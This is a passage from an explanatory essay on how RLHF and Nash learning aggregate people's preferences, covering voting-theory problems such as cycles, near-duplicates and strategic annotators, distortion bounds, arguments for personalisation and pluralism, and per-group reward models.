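Hollender and Kraiczy prefer to keep the ordinary loss and change the data. They show that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward model satisfies unanimity if the differences between the compared responses' feature vectors all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. No real dataset meets this condition, but the result suggests that developers could reduce violations of unanimity by choosing or reweighting their comparisons.

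### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions in a dataset shouldn't affect which answer wins, but under Borda's rule it does. In the example with the blunt response A, the warm response B and the gushing response C, B came first with a Borda score of 0.7 to A's 0.6. Adding three paraphrases of A puts A first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. If people are indifferent between the four blunt versions, A's score falls to 0.54, but B's falls further, to 0.52, because B is now compared with more responses that usually beat it.

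Adding a near-copy of a response can also help the original. If the third response had been a slightly clumsy paraphrase of B instead of a gushing response, 60 per cent of people might have ranked A, the blunt response, first and the other 40 per cent last, with everyone preferring B to its paraphrase. These are the same rankings as before, so B would again overtake A, this time because somebody added a worse version of B.

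Halpern and colleagues describe a formal test devised by Procaccia and co-workers. When a dataset gains a response very close to an existing one, the two should receive nearly equal scores, and the scores of all the existing responses should barely move. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training fails this test. Procaccia and co-workers propose to minimise a weighted loss instead:

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y beats z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)².

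The first sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses y and z. The second runs over all responses and, with λ above zero, keeps the scores finite. The weight w(y) is the probability that a point picked at random from the space of possible responses is closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. Four close paraphrases therefore share roughly the weight that one response would have alone. If A, B and C each start with a weight of a third, the four blunt versions get about a twelfth each, and B stays first.

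Procaccia and co-workers prove that this loss passes the test if win rates change gradually as responses move through the embedding space. The condition can fail even for very similar responses. Almost everyone may prefer a response to a copy of it with an obvious spelling mistake, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while hardly changing its embedding. The weights also depend on the developer's choice of embedding, so someone still has to decide when two responses count as the same answer. A bizarre response could receive a large weight just because it represents a large, otherwise empty region.

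### Majority cycles

Suppose three equal groups rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

As with rock-paper-scissors, the fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split for each pair, although the real split is two to one. Equal scores are a fair summary of a symmetrical situation. If the scores were exactly equal, the optimal policy would copy the reference policy's proportions.

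But real scores are never exactly equal. If random variation in the data gives one response a lead of 0.05, and β is 0.01, optimisation multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their small model on this cycle, with three colours as the responses, the RLHF policy answered green every time. Two thirds of the artificial population preferred one of the other colours to green.

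Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among poor responses does no harm if everybody prefers some other response to all of them. Cycles matter when they involve the best responses, and I know of no good estimate of how often that happens in preference data.

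### Honest reporting

Borda's rule fails the test of honest reporting, because the people who want bluntness can make the blunt response win by claiming to prefer gushing to warmth. Just over a third of them would need to lie. The blunt response, A, scores 0.6. The warm response, B, scores 0.7 minus half the share of the population that lies, so A wins once that share exceeds 0.2.

A simpler form of manipulation works even with two responses. If someone's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model and the two responses' scores differ by 1, they would honestly pick the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time. They can gain influence over the fitted score by always picking it.

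Changing the voting rule doesn't get rid of this problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. Rules that use chance can avoid both outcomes. For example, if a developer picked an annotator at random and adopted that person's favourite response, nobody could gain by misreporting a favourite.

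Paid annotators have little motive to lie, and they can't see the totals they would need to judge whether a lie would help. Users with a political motive wouldn't need to know any voting theory to lie strategically, since marking down the strongest rival is an obvious tactic.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

When majority preferences form a cycle, any single winner loses a majority vote to another response. A maximal lottery avoids this by assigning a probability to each response. Let the margin M(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery is maximal if, against any rival lottery, the expected value of M(y, z) is at least zero when y is drawn from the maximal lottery and z from the rival.

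In the cycle, each majority wins by a margin of 1/3. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery gives to responses A, B and C. The expected margin of the lottery is (c − b)/3 against A, (a − c)/3 against B and (b − a)/3 against C. In a maximal lottery none of these can be negative, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, at one third each.

A response that beats every other by majority vote is called the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the earlier example, the blunt response is the Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy versions of the conditions in Arrow's theorem adapted to lotteries.

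Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-workers introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people would prefer the first, without giving either response a score. They then look for the policy

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where P(π beats π′) is the probability that people prefer a response from π to a response from π′. This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, meaning that neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Since both players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. In practice, a language model approaches the equilibrium by competing against its own responses, usually with a KL penalty for both players.

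Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without the penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. They trained Gemma 2 2B with a method of this kind. The model gave each colour in the cycle about a third of the time. In the example where three of the five people liked blue best, it answered blue whether or not green was an option. The test used one prompt, three possible answers and artificial voters, so it confirms the theory but shows little about realistic conversations.

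The probabilities in a maximal lottery aren't shares of public support. Suppose the three groups in the cycle make up 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the population instead of a third each. A beats B by a margin of 0.3, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. The maximal lottery gives A 50 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. C gets a higher probability than B although fewer people rank it first.

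This lottery is also open to manipulation. The 35 per cent who rank the responses B, C, A get A, their least favourite, half the time. If they claimed to prefer C to B, C would beat both A and B with 60 per cent of the vote, and the lottery would always choose C, their second choice. Many of them would prefer that result to the original lottery.

Near-duplicates cause fewer problems for the lottery than for Borda's rule, but they still cause some. According to Halpern and colleagues, an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but a copy that differs very slightly can.

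### How much average utility a method can lose

Axioms show whether a method can fail, and distortion measures how badly. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of it.

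Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of RLHF and Nash learning. They assume that each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone who values y above z by v picks y with probability σ(ηv), where the choice sharpness η is the same for everyone. They also assume unlimited comparisons for the main results and treat each prompt separately.

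Nash learning has a distortion of

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, and for large η it is at least about η. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

| η | Choices of a favourite over a response worth 1 less | Nash learning | RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
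| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | at most 1.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | at most 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | at most 25 |

No method can beat Nash learning's figure if each person supplies one comparison. In one example, η = 5, a fifth of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, and the remaining four fifths value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The first group nearly always chooses A, while the second, whose preference is weak, chooses against it only 62 per cent of the time. As a result, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other response, so the data don't distinguish A from the rest even though its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many responses, any method will probably miss A and achieve about two fifths of the highest possible average utility.

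The proof that Nash learning does no worse is short. Write U for average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that for any two policies,

P(π beats π′) − 1/2 ≤ η × (U(π)/4 − ℓ U(π′)), where ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic function at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Let π be the Nash policy and π′ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left-hand side can't be negative, and therefore U(π′)/U(π) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which is the formula above. The RLHF formula has a square because its proof has to use this kind of inequality twice. It needs both uses because Borda's rule compares the winner and the best response with the average opponent instead of with each other.

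Nash learning keeps the same guarantee when the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference, provided it is compared with the best policy within the same limit. RLHF does much worse, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η.

Suppose η = 10 and there are three responses. Out of every 1,000 people, 999 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while one values B at 1 and the others at 0. The average value of A is therefore about 0.1, and that of B is only 0.001. Suppose also that C appears in the comparison pool 2,000 times as often as A or B, so that the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. The majority almost never choose either of them over C. B beats C about 0.10 per cent of the time, mostly because the minority prefers it, and A beats C about 0.06 per cent of the time, so B gets the higher score.

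This does no harm if the policy can write C, which has the highest score and also the highest average value. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often and C almost never. A limit on the KL divergence can then let the policy shift freely between A and B but prevent it from shifting to C. RLHF then trains the policy to write B nearly every time, and people get about a hundredth of the value that A would have given them.

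The example relies on comparing responses that the policy would hardly ever write. Developers sometimes train on comparisons of other models' responses, though presumably with a less extreme mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparison pool matches the reference policy. They also find that no bound based on η holds if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They point out that this could affect public leaderboards that fit a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, since Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

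These figures are all worst cases, and a method with a better guarantee can still do worse on a particular population. In the example of the blunt, warm and gushing responses, with η = 20, suppose the 60 per cent who like bluntness value the three at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the others value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. The blunt response beats the warm one in 53 per cent of comparisons and the gushing one in 60 per cent, so Nash learning always produces it, with an average utility of 0.6. RLHF without a KL penalty produces the warm response, with an average utility of 0.94.

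Distortion also depends on where zero is set on the value scale. In the example with the enthusiasts, adding 1 to everybody's values would change the ratio from 0.2 to 0.08 into 1.2 to 1.08, reducing the distortion from 2.5 to about 1.1. Comparisons don't reveal the zero point, so a distortion of 2.5 has a clear meaning only if a value of 0 means that the response is worthless to someone.

### When RLHF respects majorities

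Xiao, Shi and colleagues argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite failing so many of these tests, because preference data usually contain only one judgment of each pair. They prove that if each possible pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one judgment, ordinary reward modelling ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. It also reproduces the majority's ranking of all responses whenever that ranking is consistent.

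The proof uses the fact that each win rate is now either 0 or 1. As with majority labels, the fitted scores then follow Copeland's rule, so a response that beats all its rivals must come first.

When each pair gets only one judgment, the "majority" in this theorem is whoever made that judgment. In the example where 60 per cent prefer the blunt response to each of the others, suppose a different random annotator judges each pair. The blunt response wins both of its comparisons 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), the warm response wins both of its own 40 per cent of the time, and the remaining 24 per cent of cases are cycles. The theorem holds in every case, but the true majority's favourite comes first in little more than a third of them.

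Pooling data across prompts brings back the original problem. A reward model uses one network for all prompts, so a thousand similar prompts with one judgment per pair act rather like one prompt with a thousand judgments per pair, and the fitted scores move back towards the Borda order of the whole population. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a separate score for each response. A more ordinary explanation for RLHF's success is that people agree about many of the responses it ranks.

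Xiao, Shi and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with the majority "largely incidental" because it results from developers not wanting to pay for a second judgment of each pair. For datasets with several judgments per pair, they recommend training on the majority's choice. They prove that this method satisfies unanimity and always ranks a Condorcet winner first if annotators provide complete rankings and each response can have any score. The second condition matters because Ge and colleagues showed that training on majority labels doesn't guarantee unanimity when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

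They also propose a more demanding goal for models that generate a range of responses, which is to divide people into groups whose preferences each fit a Bradley-Terry model and give each group influence in proportion to its size. A simple approximation is to produce each response in proportion to the number of people who rank it first. In the running example, the policy would write the blunt response 60 per cent of the time and the warm one 40 per cent. Ordinary reward modelling doesn't generally produce these proportions. This approximation is equivalent to picking an annotator at random and adopting that person's favourite, so nobody has a reason to lie about their first choice.

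### One policy for everyone

Nash learning removes the single score but still produces a single policy. Its preference model predicts how often people in general prefer one response to another, and has no input that identifies the user. If 60 per cent of people want the blunt reply about tomorrow's presentation and 40 per cent want the warm one, Nash learning without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives the blunt reply, as it would if the split were 51 to 49. RLHF with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both replies equal probability would produce the warm one 40 per cent of the time.

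Nash learning also doesn't account for how much people care, except to the extent that it affects how consistently they choose. In the college-advice example, if students always choose what they value more, Nash learning would leave out the information about the Pell Grant because 80 per cent of them prefer not to see it.

In a cycle, the policy varies its responses without regard to who is asking. Each person gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time, even if they have told the developer which is which. Other rules for a single policy, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, produce a different compromise but have the same limitation. Voting rules are designed for decisions that bind everyone, such as who becomes mayor, but a chatbot can give two people different answers to the same question.

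## Does aggregation overlook individual values?

If a chatbot can answer two people differently, a developer who trains it to answer everyone alike needs a reason. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should stop training on pooled preferences and fit models to individual users instead. This position paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is a direct recent statement of the complaint that aggregation overlooks individual values. The complaint has roughly five steps:

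1. Users differ in values that bear on which response is better. This is an empirical claim.
2. A single score keeps only a summary of those differences. This is a mathematical claim.
3. Training acts on the summary. This is partly mathematics and partly a description of what developers do.
4. Some users therefore get responses that they would reject on reflection. This is an empirical claim, despite the "therefore".
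5. That is a fault, and developers should mend it. This is a moral claim.

The mathematical claims are sound, but the empirical and moral claims need more support. Under ideal conditions, pooled comparisons rank responses by their Borda scores. This ranking mostly doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one response to another, as in the Pell Grant example, and a small β then exaggerates the winner's lead.

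### Who loses from a single score

Annotators disagree mostly about length, layout and tone. Whether these are disagreements about values depends on how broadly "values" is defined. Gârbacea traces preferences to expertise, cultural background and urgency as well as to moral and political beliefs. If all of these count as values, users clearly differ in ways that matter, but if only moral and political beliefs count, the objection that aggregation overlooks individual values applies to far fewer prompts.

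Someone in the majority on one matter may be in the minority on another. Suppose 60 per cent of people are in the majority on each of three unrelated matters, such as formality, detail and tone. Only 22 per cent (0.6³) would be in the majority on all three, and with ten such matters, fewer than 1 per cent would be in the majority on all of them. Real tastes are probably correlated, which would raise these figures, but the calculation is still a good argument for Gârbacea's claim that the average user may not exist.

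The paper conflates two complaints, though. One is that aggregation produces a compromise that fully satisfies nobody. The other is that it sacrifices the minority, so that if 60 per cent of annotators want directness and 40 per cent want careful caveats, the model becomes direct. But then the majority gets exactly what it wanted, so the result isn't a compromise. A compromise wins only when an in-between response is available and has a higher Borda score, as the warm response did once a gushing one was added to the comparisons.

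Gârbacea also claims that a reward model trained on pooled data cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. In the Bradley-Terry model it can, because the score gap is large when annotators all agree and zero when they split evenly. In practice the claim may be closer to the truth, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues found similar reward gaps on disputed and undisputed pairs.

The weakest step in the argument is from a summary of preferences to a response that users would reject. Someone who prefers the blunt reply about tomorrow's presentation but gets the warm one has received a second choice, which may still be acceptable. To show that users would reject a response on reflection, researchers would have to ask them after they had thought about their reasons. Gârbacea's evidence is less direct. One finding is that the correlation between the opinions language models express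 and those of different groups is up to 0.3 higher for liberal, educated, Western groups than for others. Another is that after prolonged use of language models, nearly 70 per cent more of people's essays stayed neutral on a contested question. Both findings are worrying, but neither separates the effect of pooling preferences from the effects of the models' training text or their developers' rules.

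Hundreds of millions of people use these models and many seem content, which suggests that pooled preferences are good enough. Gârbacea answers that satisfied users have nothing better to compare the model with, and that average satisfaction can be high even when some people are badly served. Both points are fair, but without a better model for comparison, nobody knows how much the satisfied users are losing.

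The moral claim is easiest to defend for preferences like tone. Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. If one user gets a blunt reply, another who wants a warm one is no worse off. A developer who could offer this cheaply and safely would have little excuse for refusing. The argument fails when a response affects someone other than its reader, or when personalisation itself causes harm, such as manipulation or loss of privacy.

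### Preferences and values

The critique is about values, but the training data contain preferences. A preference here is a choice between two texts, and a value is the reason or standard behind that choice.

Suppose two users both prefer a blunt reply to a warm one, the first because it is shorter and the second because they dislike sympathy from a machine. If they then choose between a long blunt reply and a short warm one, the first user picks the warm reply and the second picks the blunt one. A model trained only on their earlier, identical choices could not have predicted this difference.

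People with the same value can also have opposite preferences. Two annotators who care about honesty above everything else may disagree about which response is more honest, because one of them knows a fact that the other doesn't.

Similarly, a language model's decisions may not reveal how it reached them. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) assesses both the accuracy of models' decisions and how closely their decision processes match an organisation's policy. In one domain, models with very different process scores were about equally accurate, so someone who checked only the decisions could not have told which organisation's values a model was applying.

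### What perfect preference data would miss

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that even complete, error-free preference data would leave values out. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys that one option is better than another but not why. Beauty, humour and health are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

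They propose modeling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs these evaluations against one another where possible, and then chooses. For the reply about the presentation, the standards might be kindness and usefulness. A comparison records only the final choice. One annotator may choose the warm reply because it is much kinder, though slightly less useful, and another because it is slightly kinder and equally useful, but their recorded choices are identical.

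Sometimes people can't weigh their standards against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A person may find that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent this. If both options have the same score, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly nicer flat in the secure country, must make it the more likely choice, whereas a person who was really torn would still be torn after the improvement.

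Preferences also change, and not always because people have learned something. Preferences adapt to what is available, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that aimed to satisfy somebody's current preferences could end up manipulating them.

This argument partly strengthens the critique, because each person's own score is already a summary, so information about values is lost before anyone pools the data. But it also weakens the case for the simplest version of Gârbacea's remedy. A reward model fitted to one user's comparisons would still miss that user's reasons, even though it involves no aggregation across people.

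Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether annotators report their own preferences. Developers usually ask them which response follows the instructions better or is less harmful, rather than which they would like to receive. Their answers are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, which assess how good something is as an example of its kind, in this case an assistant's reply. On this account, RLHF trains a model towards a standard for assistants, and the comparisons are evidence of what that standard requires.

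If that is right, a user with unusual tastes can't complain that training miscounted their preference, because nobody was counting users' preferences. They can still object that the standard is bad, or that people like them had no part in setting it.

Suppose a developer asks people whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence of what people would enjoy, but they don't settle whether the model should generate the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto.

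The best-known theoretical argument for aggregation is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Applied to AI, it assumes that the preferences of every person and of the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If so, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of people's utility functions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who find some options incomparable don't satisfy the axioms, and that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the theorem can't provide. The theorem also does little to justify RLHF, because Borda scores aren't weighted sums of utilities.

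Their alternative is to train a general-purpose model towards the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values, leaves hard choices to that person, recognises that the person's values can matter more than an immediate request, and respects other people's interests. It still has to learn what each user wants as part of doing the job well.

So the argument redirects the critique more than it strengthens it. The question becomes who decides what a good assistant does, and people will disagree about that too. One person may think a good assistant should give a panicking user the blunt reply they asked for, while another may think it should be gentle regardless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. That seems right for a rule against helping with fraud, but much less obvious for political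 questions.

### Putting values in the prompt

One reply to the critique is that users can say in the prompt what they want. The score r(x, y) depends on the whole prompt x, so it can change when the prompt does. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer the blunt reply to the original prompt. If the user adds that they can't stand sympathy, perhaps 95 per cent will choose the blunt reply. If another user asks for reassurance, most of the same annotators will choose the warm one. One reward model can then rank the two replies differently for the two users. Pooling the annotators' choices does little harm here because the annotators agree about what each user wants.

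This is a strong objection to the claim that a single score must overlook individual values, because much of the problem comes from missing information about the user rather than from the Bradley-Terry formula.

But the objection relies on users spelling out what they want, and the usual reason for collecting comparisons is that people struggle to do this. Conversation helps, since a user can reject one reply and ask for another. Gârbacea adds that repeatedly rewriting prompts is tiring, and that a prompt can guide a model's surface behaviour more easily than its underlying reasoning.

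Annotators must also judge these prompts from the user's point of view. If someone asks for advice from a strict religious standpoint, annotators should consider which response a person of that faith would endorse. Annotators who don't share the faith may reward a caricature of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can respond to a stated perspective without representing it accurately. The obvious way to check its accuracy is to ask people who hold that perspective.

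### Answers that affect other people

Some answers affect people who never see them, and some preferences, such as wanting help to harass a neighbour, should not be served. Critics of personalisation also worry that if every user has a different model, nobody can audit the models' behaviour or hold the developer to account. Gârbacea accepts much of this criticism and proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviour into three categories.

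| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personalise | Tone, length, format, technical level |
| Personalise with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, vulnerable people, emotionally charged situations |
| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms other people |

The principle that behaviour may vary when its effects fall mainly on the user is harder to apply than it looks in the table. Gârbacea's own example of a difference that aggregation suppresses is the one between directness and careful caveats. Caveats are a matter of style in a restaurant recommendation, but a caveat about a medicine may be that the usual dose is dangerous for people with kidney disease, and leaving it out makes the answer less accurate. Even the reply about tomorrow's presentation arguably needs safeguards, because the user is panicking.

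Someone has to set these limits for all users before a model can treat each of them differently. Bounded personalisation therefore leaves fewer questions to decide collectively, but some remain. Gârbacea wants people to set the limits through transparent deliberation and to be able to contest them, and compares this to how legal systems make rules for people with different values.

For questions of harm, it may be better to change the aggregation rule than to personalise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators don't recognise an antisemitic trope, a majority vote will let it through. They suggest selecting annotators from the groups a harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about it. When annotators seriously disagree, a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Someone could accept that equal weighting overlooks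 these people's values and still want one model for everybody.

### Fair principles instead of tallies

Some philosophers doubt that counting preferences, however carefully, could justify a model's behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning a system with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. He argues that because people's moral beliefs vary so widely, theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection rather than the true moral principles.

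In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two popular goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both goals give too little guidance to systems that deal with several parties in many different settings, and that neither addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI systems instead with principles that result from a fair process.

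Suppose a fair process concluded that chatbots should stay neutral on abortion. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, a user who wanted the chatbot to take their side would have no grievance just because they disliked the answer. But they could reasonably object if the neutral answer came from contractors' choices, combined by a rule that nobody had announced or defended. The view therefore supports the complaint that fitting a score settles moral questions without giving anyone a reason, but not the demand that a model serve every user's values.

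One candidate for a fair process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than people who knew their position, and were also more likely to endorse them on reflection. The researchers found that this came from greater concern for fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk. But the veil only made that choice more common, so a developer still needs a rule for aggregating the choices of participants who disagree.

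Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, are more pessimistic. They consider disagreement between moral outlooks that are each coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, and they follow Rawls in expecting it to be permanent. They argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI fail to show either that a morally controversial output is justified or that it is politically legitimate. Their examples include sentencing suspects, allocating medical resources and processing loan applications. The argument applies much less to a chatbot's tone, which hardly needs public justification.

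### Constitutions and specifications

Developers now write down much of how their models should behave. That weakens the claim that training acts on a summary of annotators' preferences, because a written rule can determine how a model should respond, regardless of what the annotators would have chosen.

Members of the public can help write the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project begun in 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

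Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this among the methods that make principles, rather than preferences, the explicit target of training. It is still a form of aggregation, though a more open one than RLHF. Its weakness is that the constitution left out proposals that divided the participants. A model trained on it therefore has agreed principles for the easier questions but must rely on something else for the contested ones.

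AI companies' documents now separate fixed rules from defaults. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks instructions by authority, so developers or users can override some guidelines but not the fixed rules. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 sets a few hard constraints and a larger number of adjustable defaults. Businesses that build products on the model can change some of these defaults, and users can change others within the limits the business allows, for example by asking for blunt or harsh feedback.

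These arrangements resemble bounded personalisation and answer part of the critique. Users who want the blunt reply can ask for it, as the document states, but those who don't ask still get a default that the company chose.

Written principles also require judgment from the people or models that apply them. Two annotators may agree that a response should be honest and should reduce a patient's anxiety, yet prefer different responses because they rank those principles differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure it. On two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, these measures show how annotators implicitly prioritise principles. The researchers think there is currently too much discretion and warn of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance. A reward model fitted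 to such choices learns the annotators' combined priorities, even if they all applied the same principles.

### Three kinds of pluralism

People who say that a model ignores their values may be asking for different things. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, either separately or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers may add limits, for example for safety.

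A steerably pluralistic model takes a prompt x and an attribute a, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and gives a response that faithfully reflects that attribute.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, like the matching policies described earlier.

| Complaint | Pluralism that would meet it |
|---|---|
| "The model never mentions my view." | Overton |
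| "The model won't answer by my standards, even when I ask." | Steerable |
| "The model misrepresents how common my view is." | Distributional |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism because it steers a model towards one user's values. Of the three kinds of pluralism, only the steerable kind helps the two users who each have a presentation tomorrow. A reply that was blunt in one paragraph and gushing in the next would probably annoy them both, and a model that matched the population would choose a tone regardless of which user was asking.

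On a contested political question, a single score can favour a response that includes minority views, but only if enough annotators prefer a balanced answer to their own side's. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF may already encourage such Overton-pluralistic responses to the extent that people prefer them. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators support one side and 40 per cent the other, and they compare two partisan answers and a balanced one. If everyone ranks their own side's answer first and the balanced answer second, the majority's partisan answer has a Borda score of 0.6 and the balanced one has 0.5. The balanced answer scores highest once more than an eighth of each side prefers it to their own side's answer.

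Developers can also train models directly to give several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with several community-specific models and used another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to give several perspectives by itself.

Each kind of pluralism has its own risks. A badly chosen set of reasonable answers creates false balance. Steering towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype of its members. With distributional pluralism, it isn't clear which population a chatbot with users all over the world should match.

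Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives a model may adopt. A more pluralistic model won't satisfy a user who objects to how a company made that decision. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal addresses this objection to the process.

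## Learning preferences for each group or user

Most methods for adapting a language model to different people keep the Bradley-Terry formula but give each user u a separate score:

P(user u prefers y to y′) = σ(r_u(x, y) − r_u(x, y′)).

Here r_u(x, y) is user u's score for response y to prompt x. The methods differ in how many separate scores they learn and how much information they need about each user.

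Suppose that responses differ only in warmth and brevity. Response A scores 2 for warmth and 0 for brevity, and response B the reverse. One user cares only about warmth, so A leads by 2 for her and she picks it with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Another user cares only about brevity and picks B with the same probability. If both make the same number of comparisons, A wins half of all the comparisons, and a model fitted to the pooled data gives the two responses equal scores. That model predicts each user's next choice correctly only half the time, while a model with the right scores for each user would be correct 88 per cent of the time. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a similar tie between users who want detailed responses and users who want concise ones.

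### A reward model for each group

The coarsest remedy is to learn one reward model for each of a few groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) do this without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups. An algorithm then assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model makes that person's choices most probable, retrains each reward model on its group's choices, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The dataset must contain several comparisons per annotator and show who made them, but it needs no demographic information.

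All the groups still share one policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so each update improves the policy for whichever group currently gets the lowest average reward.

Suppose 80 per cent of users care only about warmth and 20 per cent only about brevity. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that always writes A has an average value of 1.6 but a value of 0 for the brevity group. The maximin policy writes A and B equally often, which gives each group a value of 1 and so an average of 1.

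Like any rule based on the lowest reward, this one depends on the zero point of each group's scores, so a developer first has to put the scores on a common scale.

In the main test, GPT-4 simulated all the users, following written descriptions of what each group liked. The algorithm correctly sorted all 60 users, 30 from each of two groups, by its fourth round. The researchers then trained Tülu 2 7B and had GPT-4 compare its responses to 50 prompts with those of the original model. Across six groups in three such experiments, the maximin policy's win rate was between 0.8 and 8 points higher than that of a policy trained on pooled data from equal numbers of both groups. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points, so this is weak evidence, although the maximin policy did better in all six groups.

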